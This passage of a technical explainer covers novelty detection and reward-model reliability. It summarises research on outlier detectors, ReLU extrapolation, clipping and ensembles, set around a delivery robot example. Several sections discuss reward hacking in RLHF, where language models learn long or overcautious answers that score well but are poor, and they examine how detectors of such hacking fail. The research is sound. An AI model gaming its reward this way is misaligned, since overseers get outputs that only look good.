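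They measure how much of a feature-based detector's error comes from the features themselves. To do this, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. They treat this classifier's error rate as the minimum for any detector that uses the same features. On the hardest test, that minimum was still above 5% for the largest network they tried.

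The second source is irrelevant features. Choosing the best subset of directions for a given kind of unfamiliar image raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind made detection worse for others. A firm that doesn't know what its robot will meet in town can't choose the directions in advance.

Uncertainty can also be high for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure of the label. Uncertainty distinguished these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A model can be confident about something entirely new, too. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, uncertainty scores from 14 models accepted on average more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model that was 96% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from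 another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets as familiar.

Li and colleagues also object to relying on epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more data would remove. With unlimited familiar data, the model becomes certain of its parameters and this uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. In their small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as they added familiar data.

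Training on examples of the unfamiliar helps only if the examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that come later. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third class for everything else, assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the first two. Training a different classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outliers reduced its accuracy on familiar classes in altered conditions by more than 10%.

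In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found that some apparent detector failures are faults in the benchmark. One detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The model had trained on memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class, and the detector's reference set included them. The AUROC rose to 0.911 after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model. But correcting such faults doesn't remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 clean tests, a classifier with access to the labels separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. Balachandran considers the two findings complementary.

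More recent benchmarks also support the criticism. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set and tests 21 detectors on each supervised model. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, even the best detector accepted most of the unfamiliar ones.

For a reward, the objection applies with some changes. The firm already knows that the town differs from the depot, and needs to know whether the reward is still right there. A detector built on the reward model's features can warn that the model is working outside the range of its training, which is useful but covers only part of what the firm wants to know. Irrelevant features are still a problem, because the firm can't say in advance which directions will matter.

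### InfoRM: outliers in a compressed representation

Two methods for language models use the reward model's features to find responses that it scores too highly. Developers usually train a language model in three stages. They first train it to imitate good responses, then train a reward model on pairs of responses of which people preferred one, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that people prefer A with probability

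1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

In the last stage, the language model may learn to give responses that score well but aren't good, such as needlessly long or overcautious ones. This is called reward hacking.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into an internal representation. Its training objective favours representations that predict human preferences and penalises them for retaining other information about the response. This is meant to remove features, such as length, that only happen to accompany preferred responses.

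Their reference set is the language model's responses after the first stage, before any reinforcement learning. They compute the mean and covariance of these responses in the compressed representation, then the squared Mahalanobis distance of each later response. If the reference responses are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least that large. They flag a response when this probability is below a limit such as 0.01. With fifty dimensions, that means a squared distance above 76, the same threshold as in the earlier comparison with range checks. The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of responses they flag.

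With that limit, ordinary responses would produce an MOP of about 1%, so only a clearly higher MOP is a sign of trouble. If the reference responses have more extreme values than a bell curve, the normal MOP will be higher. Developers can watch the MOP during training and stop when it rises, or use it to choose training settings. Miao and colleagues also add the distance to the training objective as a penalty. They say this restricts the language model less than the usual method of discouraging changes to the probabilities of individual words.

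In tests across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were pronounced outliers, while normal responses after reinforcement learning stayed close to the reference set. GPT-4, another language model, decided which responses counted as hacked, so the finding depends on its judgement. Although the representation discards much of the information about a response, hacked responses probably stand out in it because reinforcement learning raises the reward by pushing the features the reward model does use to extreme values, as in the steep street example. A response that was bad for a reason absent from the preference data could still look normal.

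### Caution: penalising unpredictable features

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution*, which applies when a reward model picks the best of several answers, leaves both the reward model and the language model unchanged. The more answers there are, the greater the chance that one of them exploits an error in the reward model. Yu, Wu and Block train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations at a chosen layer, using ordinary answers from the language model. They then score each answer as

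reward − λ × (squared prediction error)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Random network distillation also uses a prediction error of this kind, but with a random network as the target.

In the main experiment, a language model with three billion parameters answered school mathematics questions from the GSM8K dataset. The second network trained only on answers to other GSM8K questions. Yu and colleagues then applied it, without further training, to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidates, and in brackets the best result for any number of candidates up to 512.

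| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there.

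On GSM8K with 512 candidates, predicting the reward model's activations gave up to 81.0% correct answers, while predicting a random network's output gave at most 74.9%. The networks with the lowest training error, 0.127, ended at 78.4% and 80.2%, but simpler ones with errors between 0.242 and 0.281 reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the more powerful networks also predicted the activations for unusual answers well, just as an autoencoder can reconstruct states unlike its training data.

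In one example, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step answer first among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry, although it was wrong and lacked the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For another question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. So at least part of the gain probably comes from favouring answers in the usual format, which on these tasks are also more often correct. The same penalty would lower the ranking of the best answers on a task where those answers look unusual.

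## Extreme values and the confidence of neural networks far from their data

Many networks already report how sure they are, so the cheapest novelty score would be a network's own lack of confidence. An image classifier computes a score f for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

P(class k) = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

A classifier's confidence is the largest probability it assigns to any class. For a very common type of neural network, confidence rises towards 1 when an input is far enough from the training data, so low confidence is not a reliable sign that an input is unfamiliar.

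### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

Most of these networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes relu(x) = max(0, x). A unit is off when it outputs 0 and on when it passes its input through unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by and adds constants, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Each pattern of on and off units applies in one region of the input space, and the output has a different slope in each region, so the network is a piecewise linear function.

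Multiplying any input x by a growing number α moves it along a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. There are finitely many regions, because n units have at most 2ⁿ patterns. The ray therefore changes region finitely many times and then stays in one region, where the output changes at a constant rate.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove a theorem about classifiers. The network may have fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units, but its output layer must be linear. In each region, its scores are f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class. The theorem requires that no region's V has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition.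 Under this condition, for almost every input x, the confidence at αx approaches 1 as α grows.

The proof uses the last region on the ray, where the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, with v_k the row of V for class k. Since the rows differ, one class has the largest v_k · x, except on a negligible set of inputs where two classes tie. That class's lead over every other class grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of 0.1α, the confidence is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 50 and 99.995% at α = 100.

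Dividing all the scores by a constant, a standard correction for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Refusing to classify low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high far from the training data.

Hein and colleagues also measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so most of the scaled images were no longer valid, and the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. But after they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on more than 98% of the images.

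Confidence still helps to detect ordinary foreign images. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.95 on new images of the kind it was trained on and 0.80 on house numbers, and the AUROC was 0.850. But a detector with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Confidence failed when a program adjusted noise images to make the network as confident as possible. The average confidence on these images was 1.000 and the AUROC was 0.035, so the detector ranked nearly all the noise as more familiar than real photographs.

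### A learned reward beyond its data

A reward model has a single output and usually no confidence at all, but the geometry is the same. Suppose the firm also runs a delivery van and trains a very small ReLU network on staff judgements of how well it drives at speeds *s* up to 10 m/s. The staff like the van to be quick, but care less about extra speed above 5 m/s. The network learns

r = 0.5 relu(s) − 0.4 relu(s − 5)

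which rises by 0.5 per m/s up to 5 m/s and by 0.1 per m/s after that. The reward is 3 at 10 m/s, where the staff have judged it. At 30 m/s, a motorway speed, it is 5. At 1,000 m/s, which only a faulty sensor or a bug in a simulator could produce, it is 102. The staff's opinion of 1,000 m/s had no part in that number, because the last slope simply continues. A range check on the speed would catch all of this.

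If the network had learned a slightly negative last slope, the predicted reward would fall without limit instead. In the data, only the trend just below 10 m/s determines the direction beyond it.

The van's reward model also provides something like a confidence level. A model trained on comparisons predicts that people prefer A to B with a probability that depends on r(A) − r(B). For 1,000 m/s against 10 m/s the difference is 99, so the predicted probability that the staff prefer 1,000 m/s differs from 1 only in the 43rd decimal place. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, notes that some researchers use this difference in rewards to measure uncertainty about a preference. By that measure, the model's predictions are most certain where the reward has grown to extreme values.

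### Why an optimiser goes there

An agent that maximises a learned reward tends to choose states whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 unfamiliar states each have a true reward of 1, and that the model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 4.2, so an agent that can reach all these states will prefer that one to a familiar state with a true reward of 3. The problem is worse if the predicted reward rises steadily, because the largest error is then at the end of the range, where it is easy to find.

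*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) shows the effect in simulated robots. It trained a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of an action, on logged data and then looked for the action with the highest estimate. In four tasks, the logged actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum size. The actions that maximised the Q-function averaged 95% to 99%, almost always at the edge of what the robot could do. A Q-function is not a reward function, but the same reasoning applies to any learned function that an agent maximises.

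Reward models for language models have a similar problem. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) calls a response supported if the original model could have produced every part of it. The reward model predicted preferences well for supported responses but poorly for unsupported ones. Exploration during reinforcement learning produces unsupported responses, and some of them get rewards that are too high.

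### Networks that drift towards a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports contrasting results, in which predictions on unfamiliar inputs often approach a fixed value. This value is close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network could make if it had to ignore its input. For a network trained with squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average of the training labels. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, which usually means low confidence.

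The researchers measured how unfamiliar a dataset was by training a simple model to tell it apart from the training data. Across eight datasets, predictions moved closer to the constant as the two became easier to tell apart. The datasets included blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users.

According to Kang and colleagues, the drift occurs because training aligns each layer's weights with the directions in which familiar inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that fit these directions less well, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which in trained networks add up to roughly the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues prove parts of this explanation for simplified ReLU networks.

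The two findings are compatible, since they concern different inputs.

| | Values run away | Predictions drift to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | a proof, and tests with scaled-up noise | experiments on eight datasets, with a proof for simplified networks |
| Networks | ReLU or leaky ReLU with a linear output and no layer normalisation | large image networks and a language model, with and without normalisation |
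| Inputs | scaled up without limit, in any number of dimensions | many dimensions and an ordinary overall size |
| Known exceptions | inputs with a fixed range, such as pixels, are not covered directly | adversarial images, and some kinds of noise |
| Likely case for a reward | a few unbounded features, such as speed | camera images or text |

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, suggest a reason for the difference. Their theory of very wide networks implies that, when the input has very many dimensions, a network's output changes little until the input becomes very large. Their proof that values can grow without bound also relies on conditions that are unlikely to hold for such data.

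The exceptions matter for reinforcement learning because an agent that searches for high rewards may find them. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the internal signals grew instead of shrinking and the predictions moved away from the constant. The agent's search is similar because it also looks for inputs that raise the output. Exceptions can also occur without a search. The predictions of a network that estimated people's ages drifted to the constant when the photographs were blurred but not when they had speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles.

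Drifting to a constant prediction isn't necessarily safe either. In one experiment by Kang and colleagues, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes, which earned 1 if right and −4 if wrong, and for abstaining, which earned 0. The average reward for naming a class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the images became noisier, the predictions approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the agent abstained more often. An ordinary classifier on the same images almost never abstained, because its constant solution doesn't include that option.

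Suppose, however, that the delivery robot learned its reward from camera images and the average reward at the depot was 1.0 per step. A street scene unlike anything at the depot would then get a reward of about 1.0, twice the reward for passing a person considerately indoors. A detector that checks only the reward would not flag the scene, because 1.0 is an ordinary value.

For a reward model trained on comparisons, no constant prediction is best, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Some training methods add a small penalty that makes one constant best. One of the models in *RewardUQ* has a penalty on the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which makes 0 the best constant. Rewards for familiar answers then lie on both sides of 0, so an unfamiliar answer whose reward drifts to 0 still scores higher than many bad but familiar ones.

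### Policy entropy

Before reinforcement learning had benchmarks for novelty detection, some researchers tried the policy's own confidence. A policy that chooses among several actions gives each a probability π(a|s), and its entropy

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

is 0 when it is certain of one action and highest when all are equally likely. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, reasoned that training makes a policy decisive in the states it encounters, so high entropy should reveal the others.

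They tested this on CoinRun, a simple platform game that generates its levels at random. Each policy trained on four levels, and the unfamiliar states came from new levels. Of 40 policies, 8 learned to play well enough for the test. With the fully trained policies, the AUROC of the entropy score ranged from 0.516 to 0.761, and the score mostly did worse than the three detectors they compared it with. With copies of the same policies saved after the first update, its AUROC ranged from 0.706 to 0.784, the best overall.

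That result undermines the reasoning, since a policy after one update has hardly learned to be decisive anywhere. The trained policies had probably also become decisive on new levels, because they had learned to run right in every level. Entropy can be high in familiar states too, for example when the robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side. Entropy also can't reveal a wrong reward, because a robot trained on a reward that favours racing past pedestrians will learn to do so with low entropy.

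### Clipping and normalisation

A detector can also miss an extreme value because other code has already clipped it. Software for reinforcement learning commonly standardises each feature and clips it to a fixed range before passing it to the network, as in random network distillation. This keeps training stable and also prevents the inputs from growing without limit.

Suppose the delivery robot's speeds at the depot have an average of 1 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the software standardizes each speed and clips it at 5 standard deviations. Every speed above 3.5 m/s then becomes 5, whether it is 4 m/s on a steep street or 1,000 m/s from a broken sensor. A range check after clipping still works if the highest logged speed was 2 m/s, which becomes 2. But if the sensor once wrongly read 9 m/s, that reading became 5 and set the upper limit to 5. No clipped value can exceed that limit,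 so the check can never flag a high speed. A check on the raw readings would at least flag 1,000 m/s.

Many programs also keep updating the average and standard deviation while the agent runs. If the robot has spent half its recorded time at 4 m/s and half at the depot, the average is 2.5 m/s and the standard deviation about 1.5, so 4 m/s is only one standard deviation above average. The firm can avoid this by freezing both numbers when training ends.

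Some programs also clip the reward, often to between −1 and 1. This removes the steep street's advantage, since its 4.0 and the yard's 2.0 both become 1. But the fast pass beside a pedestrian already has a reward of 1.0, so clipping gives it the same reward as driving through an empty yard.

Layer normalisation does something similar inside a network. It subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). A detector that reads the values after this step can't recover their original scale. It makes sense to run a range check on the raw sensor readings, before any of this code runs.

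### What the repairs guarantee

Several changes to a network limit what it does far from its data. The table shows four of them applied to the van's reward, with illustrative settings.

| Reward | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 30 m/s | 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 102 |
| Minus 0.002 × speed² | 2.45 | 2.8 | 3.2 | −1,898 |
| Bayesian last layer, minus two standard deviations | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 62.2 |
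| Distance-aware output | 2.5 | 3.0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Capped at 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The squared term adapts an idea for classifiers. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) add a class for unfamiliar inputs, whose score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's last-layer features. The ordinary scores grow only in proportion to the features, so the extra class's score eventually overtakes them as the features grow. Rashid and colleagues prove that confidence in an ordinary class can never approach 1 as an input is scaled up. For ReLU networks, under conditions like those of Hein and colleagues, the extra class has the highest score for almost every input that is scaled up far enough.

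The proof's weakness is that it applies only far enough from the data. In the table, the reward is still higher at 30 m/s than at any speed the staff judged, and it stays higher up to 40 m/s. Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on a collection of unfamiliar examples to cover inputs closer to the data, but the proof doesn't extend to those inputs. Hein and colleagues rely on such examples alone. They trained networks to have low confidence on noise images, including noise adjusted to raise confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981, but left it at about 0.85 on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs. Scaling up noise still led to 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

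A Bayesian last layer replaces the best set of final weights with a probability distribution over them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the trained weights and needs no retraining. It also reports earlier work in which even a minimal version of this reduced the overconfidence of ReLU networks. In the table, the weight 0.4 in the van's reward has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the other weight is certain. For every m/s above 5, the reward grows by 0.1 and its standard deviation by 0.02. A cautious reward that subtracts two standard deviations therefore still rises by 0.06 per m/s. It would fall only if the weight's standard deviation exceeded 0.05. More data at the depot makes this less likely, because it makes the weights more certain.

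The method also takes the network's features as given, so it can't react to a sleeping dog that they leave out.

Researchers have mainly applied this to reward models for language models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) adds the Laplace approximation to a trained reward model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final layer of about 512 weights and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to ask people about. *RewardUQ* compared Bayesian methods with ensembles of several models and found that the size of the model and the model it was initialized from mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general language models and could have done better by starting from models already tuned to predict rewards.

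A distance-aware output depends on how close an input is to the training examples. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds a bump around itself, as in kernel density estimation, and the output is a weighted sum of the bumps. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to 0 and so is the sum. Hein and colleagues prove that, far enough from the examples, the confidence of such a classifier is within any chosen margin of 1/K, the confidence of a pure guess among K classes, and they give the distance required. For example, with two classes, bumps of the form exp(−distance²) and weights that differ by 10 in total between the classes, the confidence is within 0.05 of one half once the nearest example is 2.2 units away.

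For a reward, the output returns to 0 far from the data, which is safe only if 0 is worse than the familiar rewards. This is true for the van, but the delivery robot gets −0.5 for squeezing past a person, so it would choose to enter an unfamiliar state instead. The firm could add a constant to all the familiar rewards to keep them above 0, but the robot would then also collect more reward by making its trips longer. Distances in raw features are easy to interpret, but with camera images the firm again has to choose a representation in which distances are meaningful.

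Capping a reward at the highest value the staff judged prevents any state from exceeding that value. The van's agent no longer gains reward by speeding up from 10 to 30 m/s, but the cap gives it no incentive to slow down. The cap also hides the runaway value from anyone monitoring the reward for problems, so the firm should record the uncapped value too.

Layer normalisation gives a gentler bound. Ziomek and colleagues prove that if gradient descent trains an infinitely wide network to convergence, one such layer anywhere in the network keeps its expected output bounded for every input. For networks without such a layer, they construct training data that makes the output grow without limit. The guarantee depends on the training, since they also show that some networks with layer normalisation fit the data perfectly and still have unbounded output.

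In small experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation levelled off. On a protein structure task, the researchers trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, where networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation, against 31% without it. They caution that a bounded prediction need not be correct, and a bounded reward can still be highest at the edge. In the robot experiments of *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, the actions that maximised a Q-function with layer normalisation were still 94% to 99% of the maximum size.

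That paper therefore also trains the Q-function to give the lowest possible value to actions far outside what the robot can do, typically 100 to 1,000 times beyond the limit. This makes the function slope downwards from the edge of the data and barely changes it within the data. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a similar penalty for learned rewards, but does not use it in its experiments. The penalty lowers the predicted reward of state–action pairs that are not in the data and raises it for those that are. The designer also has to choose where the unfamiliar pairs come from. If they are all as extreme as the van at 1,000 m/s, the penalty may have little effect at 30 m/s.

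## Disagreement between several learned models

The van's reward model continued its last slope to 1,000 m/s and gave no sign that its data ended at 10 m/s. If the firm had trained several such models, their last slopes would probably have differed a little, and their predictions would have moved apart as the speed rose. Disagreement methods rely on this, and use the spread of such an ensemble's predictions as the novelty score. For K models f₁ to f_K with average prediction m(x), the spread is

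s(x) = √( (1/K) × Σ (f_k(x) − m(x))² )

Plentiful data push every model towards the same answer. Where data are scarce, many answers fit equally well, so the models may disagree.

The spread of the models' predictions should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, and ignore aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that more data does not reduce. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the distance that cars cover on a highway in a given time. If the data leave out the cars' speeds, the distances vary unpredictably, however many cars are observed. Models trained on plenty of such data would agree, because they would all predict the average distance. If the data include speeds but every car drove at the same speed, the models can disagree about other speeds,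 and data from cars at those speeds would resolve the disagreement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models trained on comparisons need a correction before their disagreement is measured. Suppose one model gives two answers the rewards 1 and 0, and another gives them 6 and 5. Both predict the same preference, yet the first answer's reward has a spread of 2.5. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the sum of the two answers' rewards, which one of the models in *RewardUQ* also uses.

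Identical models would never disagree, so the models in an ensemble must differ. Usually they start from different random weights and train on the examples in a different order. In the bootstrap, each model trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, did not use the bootstrap because models trained on less data predict worse. Reward models for text can also start from different pretrained language models, which gives more variety but takes far more computation because each language model has to be pretrained.

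### Heads, dropout and posterior samples

Several methods produce a spread without training K separate networks. Sedlmeier and colleagues use one network with ten output layers, called heads. In some versions, each head trains without a random 30% of the data. Another version adds the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The heads learn to cancel that output only on familiar data, so they can disagree more on unfamiliar data.

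Dropout switches off random units while a network trains, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units after training. It passes the same input through the network many times (40 or 80 in the tests by Sedlmeier and colleagues) and uses the variance of the outputs as the unfamiliarity score. A variant called DropConnect switches off individual weights instead of units.

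With a Bayesian last layer, engineers can sample several sets of final weights from the posterior and treat each set as a member of an ensemble. If the last layer is linear, they can instead compute the variance of the prediction directly as φᵀΣφ, where φ is the vector of last-layer features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights.

All these methods except full ensembles share most of the network between the members. If the shared layers discard the difference between a sleeping dog and an empty yard, no member can detect it.

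### Values, dynamics and rewards

The meaning of a disagreement depends on what the models predict. Suppose the firm in the earlier delivery robot example now learns the reward from staff judgements. The depot's logs include the forklift but not the wheelchair user, while the staff's judgements include the wheelchair user but not the forklift.

| The models predict | Disagreement suggests | Forklift at night | Wheelchair user in a doorway |
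|---|---|---|---|
| the best action, or its total future reward | too little practice | agree | may disagree |
| the next state | unknown consequences | agree | may disagree |
| the reward | too few judgements | may disagree | agree |

Only the reward models help determine whether the reward applies here. Value functions predict total future reward, but an ensemble of them doesn't show whether the reward applies. If the robot keeps learning in town, each value function is trained on data in which racing past pedestrians earns 1.0 a step, so they all learn to rate it highly.

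A hand-written reward formula returns only one number, so there is no disagreement to measure. To measure disagreement, the firm would have to infer a range of possible true rewards, as inverse reward design does, or train several models on staff judgements and run them alongside the formula.

Each kind of ensemble can score a proposed action before the robot moves, and so can compare all the actions it is considering.

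### Early tests on value functions

Sedlmeier and colleagues tested value functions in a small grid with two rooms. In training, the agent started in the left room and the goal lay in the right one. The test variants moved the ranges of start and goal positions towards and past each other, one column at a time. A second test used a lunar lander whose landing pad moved. The detector raised an alarm when the variance exceeded its average on the training data by more than one standard deviation.

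The results are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine. In the grid, the versions with heads scored from 0.674 on the mildest variant to 0.958 on a strong one. On the lander, the best score was 0.903. Dropout scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the grid and at most 0.484 on the lander, and its variance sometimes fell as the variants became stranger and the agent did worse.

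The lowest score, 0.674, is barely better than the 0.667 that a detector would get by always raising an alarm if familiar and unfamiliar steps were equally common. This is partly due to how the test labels steps. In the mildest variant, about 64% of episodes begin with the agent and the goal both in columns where they also appeared in training, yet the test counts every step of those episodes as unfamiliar.

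Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered the physics of the CartPole and pendulum simulations by factors of up to 20 and corrupted the images in the game Pong. They kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed. The table gives each method's best AUROC across all versions and runs.

| Method | CartPole | Pendulum | Pong |
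|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.619 | 0.910 |
| Dropout | 0.780 | 0.727 | not tested |
| DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.726 | 0.828 |

A method's best results overstate how well it works. Over five runs on the same version of CartPole, with a pole four times as long, the ensemble averaged 0.883. DropConnect's 0.992 comes from a version where its five runs scored as low as 0.693. The ensemble may have done poorly on the pendulum because a value function receives the state but not the strength of gravity. Changed physics can therefore raise the spread only by leading the agent into unusual states, and a pendulum swings through most of its possible states anyway.

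Both studies asked whether the agent was still competent. Neither included a state in which the reward was wrong.

### Agreement without familiarity

Disagreement between the models is a sign of missing data, but agreement is weaker evidence that a state is familiar, because models with the same architecture and training data tend to make similar predictions where data is missing.

Suppose the firm trains five reward models for the van, simplified to straight lines through zero, with slopes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10 per m/s. At 10 m/s, the fastest speed the staff judged, the average reward is 1 and the spread is 0.063. At 1,000 m/s, the average is 100 and the spread is 6.3. The spread works well as an alarm here because it is 100 times higher than at the fastest familiar speed. But engineers often use the spread to correct the reward instead, which they can do in several ways.

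| Rule for combining the five rewards | 10 m/s | 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 100 |
| Lowest of the five | 0.90 | 90 |
| Average minus two spreads | 0.87 | 87 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.00 | 80 |
| Average divided by (1 + spread) | 0.94 | 13.7 |

Under every rule, 1,000 m/s still gets a far higher reward than any speed the staff judged. Subtracting two spreads would make the reward fall with speed only if the slopes had a spread of more than 0.05, half their average. The lowest reward would fall with speed only if one of the models had learned a negative slope. Subtracting the variance, which grows with the square of the speed, does make the reward fall, but only above 2,500 m/s. Dividing by the spread keeps the reward below 15.8, but the reward still rises at every speed.

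Disagreement can also fail to flag an unfamiliar state. Suppose the five models learned the delivery robot's reward from judgements at the depot, where nobody saw it drive fast near a person. The sum of a speed term and a closeness term explains all of those judgements, so each model may learn roughly that sum and give a reward of about 1.0 to driving fast past a pedestrian. The models' predictions would then differ little, even though they were all wrong.

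Averaging more models doesn't remove an error they share. If each model's error in an unfamiliar state has a typical size of 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.9, the average of five models has a typical error of 0.96, while the spread of their predictions is only about 0.3. With a thousand models, the average still has a typical error of 0.95.

### Reward-model ensembles for language models

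The best evidence on reward ensembles comes from language models, because their reward models are learned and training optimises hard against those models. Coste and colleagues simulated human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. They used its labelled comparisons to train ensembles of five much smaller reward models, which shared the same data but had different random seeds. In half the experiments they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, since human judges often disagree about that much. They then optimised a language model's answers and watched for overoptimisation, where the small models' reward keeps rising while the large model's reward falls.

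One study combined the rewards from five models by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. When the ensembles were used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, a large model scored their picks about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and about 75% higher with mislabelled data. Taking the lowest reward or subtracting a multiple of the variance prevented overoptimisation entirely, whereas using the average still led to overoptimisation on mislabelled data.

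Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered performance considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance during reinforcement learning. On mislabelled data, it grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the average reward, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Optimisation therefore leads towards answers on which the models disagree, and developers could treat rising variance as a warning. The study's main weakness is that its "true" reward is a neural network, so an error shared by both sizes of model would count as correct.

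Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. At each size, the 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more and more often overestimated the same answers.

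Ensembles of reward models did better when their members had different pretraining seeds. In one test, reward models picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary scored higher in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble of five that had different seeds. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a separate language model that was not trained on that data showed more reward hacking.

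Even the most varied ensembles didn't stop certain habits from spreading:

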